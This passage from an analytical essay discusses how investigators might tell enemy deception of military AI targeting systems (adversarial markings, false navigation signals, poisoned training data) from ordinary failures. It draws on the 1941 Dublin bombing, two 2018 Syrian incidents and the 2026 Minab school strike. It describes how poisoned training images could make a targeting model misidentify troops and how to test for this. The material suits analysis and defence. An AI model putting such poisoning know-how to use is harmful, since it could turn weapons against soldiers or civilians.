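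Even a successful replay doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive the model. Suppose investigators test 10,000 random designs and none fools it. The true rate for such designs could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that looks at a million oddly painted vehicles would meet about 300 that fool it by chance, and those are the ones investigators would examine. The same marking on several vehicles, or the design file on a captured computer, would be much better evidence that an enemy intended the deception.

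**False signals** leave no physical evidence on the ground. A receiver typically logs the position it calculated, not the radio waves it received, so the log may show a smooth but false track. Recording the raw signal would help, but at five million samples a second and two bytes a sample, it takes 36 gigabytes an hour, which is manageable for a missile battery but awkward for a cheap drone. Without that recording, investigators can look for a disagreement between the satellite position and the inertial sensors, or for nearby ships, airliners and phones whose positions went wrong at the same moment. A recording from a second radar can show that an aircraft was false. These methods can show that someone was transmitting, but the deceiver's logs may be the only proof of the transmission's purpose.

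**Poisoned training data** can survive for years if the deployer keeps every version of the training set. Contractors may have deleted or relabelled pictures since the model was trained, and a model built on somebody else's public model may come without training data. If the pictures still exist, engineers can retrain the model without the suspicious ones. Training involves random choices, so one new model proves little. Comparing ten models trained with the suspicious pictures to ten trained without them would be far more convincing. If all ten of the poisoned models mistake the soldiers for enemies and none of the clean ones do, the pictures almost certainly caused the error. If four of the clean models also make the error, the pictures only made it more likely. Neither result shows whether an enemy planted the pictures or a contractor mislabelled them by accident.

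### Reasons to claim or deny deception

The deployer holds most of the records, and the deceiver knows what it planted. Each may have reasons to publish a false account.

| What the shot hit | Account that may suit the deployer | Account that may suit the deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| A dummy | It destroyed a real launcher | The decoy worked, or silence if it wants to use the trick again |
| The deployer's own troops | The enemy deceived the system | The deception worked, or the deployer is incompetent |
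| Civilians | The enemy deceived the system | The deployer's AI failed, or the deployer fired on purpose |

Blaming deception for a civilian strike lets a commander present the strike as an honest mistake and shifts blame away from the company that built the detector. But it also means admitting that an enemy can control what the weapon hits, which encourages more attempts and may deter buyers. Some deployers would rather admit to a malfunction. An admission is generally more credible when it harms whoever makes it, but outsiders can misjudge what a government sees as harmful.

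Three of the disputed cases that follow, from 1941 and 2018, did not involve AI. They show how hard it is to establish a cause even when people made the decisions.

### Dublin, May 1941

In the early hours of 31 May 1941, German aircraft dropped four bombs on Dublin, the capital of neutral Ireland. The last fell on the North Strand and killed 28 people. Five years later, a spokesman for Britain's Air Ministry said that the Royal Air Force had caused the bombing by interfering with a German navigation beam. Churchill was more cautious in a 1949 newspaper article, *Triumphs of British Science*, writing that it "may well have been an unforeseen and unintended result" of interference with the "Y apparatus", which guided a bomber along a single radio beam and measured how far it had travelled.

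Britain certainly interfered with Y, and according to Churchill, the countermeasures were ready on the first night the Germans relied on it. But he gave no evidence that they affected any aircraft near Dublin on the night it was bombed. The Irish Defence Forces' magazine, An Cosantóir (2016), rejects the theory because the signals had too short a range to guide bombers to Liverpool or Belfast. If so, the crews were not following a beam that Britain could have disturbed. The magazine blames strong, unforecast easterly winds, which blew many of the 97 aircraft off course.

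In his 2010 talk *Hostile aircraft approaching Irish*, the historian Michael Kennedy calls the theory discredited because Britain could jam beams but not bend them to send bombers to a particular place. The journalist Robert Fisk, in *Was the bombing of Dublin really a Luftwaffe mistake?*, agrees about bending but thinks Britain could have obscured the signals. Churchill's article also describes how a British transmitter strengthened one half of an earlier German beam, so that pilots drifted off course without noticing. Kennedy's objection therefore counts against the claim that Britain steered the bombers to Dublin, but not against the weaker claim that interference helped get them lost.

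Even if interference got the crews lost, something else may have made them drop their bombs. Irish guns fired on aircraft over the city at about the time the first three bombs fell. The officer who reported on the guns thought a pilot caught in the searchlights had jettisoned his bombs for safety. Kennedy cannot tell whether the guns fired before the bombs fell, because nobody had synchronised the clocks. The chart of aircraft tracks for that night is also missing from the archive, though charts for earlier days survive.

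On the night of 5–6 July 1941, the Irish Air Corps ran a test flight over Dublin in conditions similar to those of the bombing. The pilot concluded that any crew below the clouds could have found its position from the city's lights if it made an effort. This is some evidence against an innocent failure to recognise Dublin, but the test couldn't show what the German crews had heard on their radios. Kennedy favours the explanation that lost crews, low on fuel after failing to find Belfast, dropped their bombs to shed weight and get home. He doubts historians will ever settle the matter.

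Britain, the supposed deceiver, said its deception had had this effect, while Ireland, the victim, kept quiet. The Irish official Frederick Boland (1946), in *Letter from Frederick H. Boland to Owen J. Redmond*, called the Air Ministry's disclosure "stupid and unhelpful" because it might weaken Ireland's claim for compensation from Germany. He added that Dublin had had "some inkling" of the cause since June 1941, when a man named Megan wrote to an official at the Irish mission in London. Irish officials deliberately did not encourage him. They had a financial reason not to pursue the lead while it was fresh, though this doesn't show that Megan's story was true. West Germany paid compensation in the late 1950s.

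Britain had less to lose from its statements than it seems, because the war was over by 1946 and Churchill told the story in an article celebrating British science. The unforecast wind explains the scattered tracks at least as well as British interference does, so Dublin is not a proven case of deception.

### Syria's false alarm, April 2018

Early on 17 April 2018, three days after the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria, Syrian state television reported that air defences had shot down missiles over Homs province. Later that day a Syrian military source said there had been no attack. A false alarm had set off the sirens, and crews had fired several missiles.

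A commander in the regional alliance that supported the Syrian government then told Reuters that Israel and the United States had caused the alarm with a joint electronic attack on Syria's radars. The Pentagon said it had no military activity in the area, and Israel declined to comment. Nobody published a radar recording, so there is no public evidence that a false signal was present. The phrase "electronic attack" could also mean ordinary jamming.

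The commander's account would excuse crews who had wasted missiles, although it would also make the radars look vulnerable. Israel had reason to stay silent whether or not it was responsible, because Syria would learn from a denial where to look for the fault. A simpler explanation seems at least as likely: nervous crews, expecting another attack, misread a fault or a harmless echo. Only the radar data could show which explanation is right.

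In this case the official account changed within a day from a successful defence to a false alarm. A record based on the first reports would have listed an enemy missile attack that never happened.

### The Russian Il-20, September 2018

On 17 September 2018, four Israeli F-16s attacked a target near Latakia on the Syrian coast. A Syrian S-200 missile, a Soviet design from the 1960s, then hit a Russian Il-20 surveillance aircraft over the sea and killed all 15 people aboard. Russia, Israel and Syria disagreed about why the missile hit that aircraft, though none of them seriously disputed that it was Syrian.

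Russia's defence ministry said the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover, so the missile homed in on the much larger radar target. It also complained that Israel had given only about a minute's warning. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when Syria fired, and that Syrian crews had shot wildly without checking for Russian aircraft. Russia published a timeline based on its radars, and the head of Israel's air force took its data to Moscow. Neither government appears to have released raw recordings that outsiders could compare.

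Even on Russia's account, the Israeli F-16s sent no false signal. The Il-20 was a real aircraft that produced its own radar echo, and hiding behind it would be closer to using a shield than a decoy. Investigators would still need to know how close the F-16s were to it when the battery chose its target and when the missile's seeker was following the echo. If the jets had left by then, as Israel said, they could hardly have been hiding behind the Il-20.

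A week after the shootdown, Russia's defence minister announced that Syrian command posts would receive control systems that could identify every Russian aircraft. This suggests that the posts had lacked a safeguard that might have prevented the shot. That gap would not clear Israel, because the missing safeguard and the Israeli jets could both have been necessary causes. Russian officials also described the cause differently. The day after the loss, the defence ministry blamed Israel, while Vladimir Putin spoke of a chain of tragic accidents.

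### The Minab school, February 2026

AI played a part in the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Early reports gave a death toll of at least 175.

President Trump soon said that the explosion "was done by Iran", whose munitions he called inaccurate, as quoted in MEAWW's *US missile hit Iranian elementary school due to outdated intelligence*. A US official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By 11 March, American investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

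Wreckage was of limited use. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that photographs from Iran's state broadcaster showed fragments that fit an American Tomahawk cruise missile, but CNN could not confirm that they came from the school. Iran is not thought to have Tomahawks. Trump's version of events would have been much harder to disprove if both sides had used the same missile.

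Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded from the pattern of damage that accurate guided munitions hit the site, not stray weapons with failed or disrupted guidance. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. These findings make it very unlikely that someone diverted the missiles with false navigation signals, but they do not explain why the school was on the target list.

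The best public account of the Minab school strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, then recommended the site for attack, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

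The wrong label has an ordinary explanation. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images showing that the school building stood inside the Guard's naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The software may have helped to expose the problem. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

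It is therefore unclear whether the strike would have happened without an AI error. A human team with the same outdated record might have chosen the same building, but a team that spent hours on the list might have noticed a school. Investigators would have to rerun the recommendation with a corrected record and find out what recent imagery the software had. They may also have to test several models. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials were examining whether AI models or other data tools were to blame, and that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

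Part of the inquiry had not begun by July. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military finished two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but that leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows. The Pentagon had still published no findings by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg had reported that officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

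Nobody appears to have alleged that Iran or anyone else deceived the software, and no decoy, pattern, false signal or planted record has been reported. Trump's claim was about whose missile it was, not whether the software had been deceived. On the public evidence, Minab was an American error involving AI, and an old label that nobody corrected should not be attributed to deception.

### How the record could go wrong

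A deployer that finds an odd marking on a wreck and stops investigating may record an AI failure as enemy action. Any list that excludes enemy action will then omit the strike. This error is most likely when the deployer controls both the wreck and the model, because outsiders cannot rerun the model to check whether the marking caused the shot.

An enemy act can also be recorded as an AI failure. If the receiver kept no raw signal, or a contractor deleted the poisoned training images, investigators will see only a system that gave the wrong label. They may retrain or withdraw it while the deceiver, who has reason to stay silent, prepares to use the same method elsewhere.

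These two errors can cancel out in the totals. Suppose deception caused six of 20 wrong strikes. Investigators miss three of the six, while deployers falsely blame the enemy for three of the other 14. The record then lists six strikes as enemy action. That total is correct, but three of those six entries are wrong, and a researcher who compared only the totals would miss the errors.

Many events may never have a settled cause, but editors and forecasters will be pressed to choose one anyway. In September, Micah Erfan (2026) gave a single cause in the headline of a newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The article lists old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, and its source is Bloomberg's reporting on a review that the Pentagon had not released. Someone who copied the headline into a database would record an official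 finding that did not exist. Every count of the deaths at Minab is above the minimum of 100 in one of Metaculus's questions, so the strike's place in such a record depends on whether the cause was an AI malfunction, human negligence or both.

An honest record can give a probability instead of a verdict. Suppose three disasters happen in successive years, and the evidence gives independent chances of 30%, 50% and 90% that an AI error was necessary for each. The chance that the earliest was the first AI disaster is 30%. For the second it is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and for the third it is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%. The chance that at least one was an AI disaster is therefore about 97%, but no single event is more than 35% likely to have been the first.
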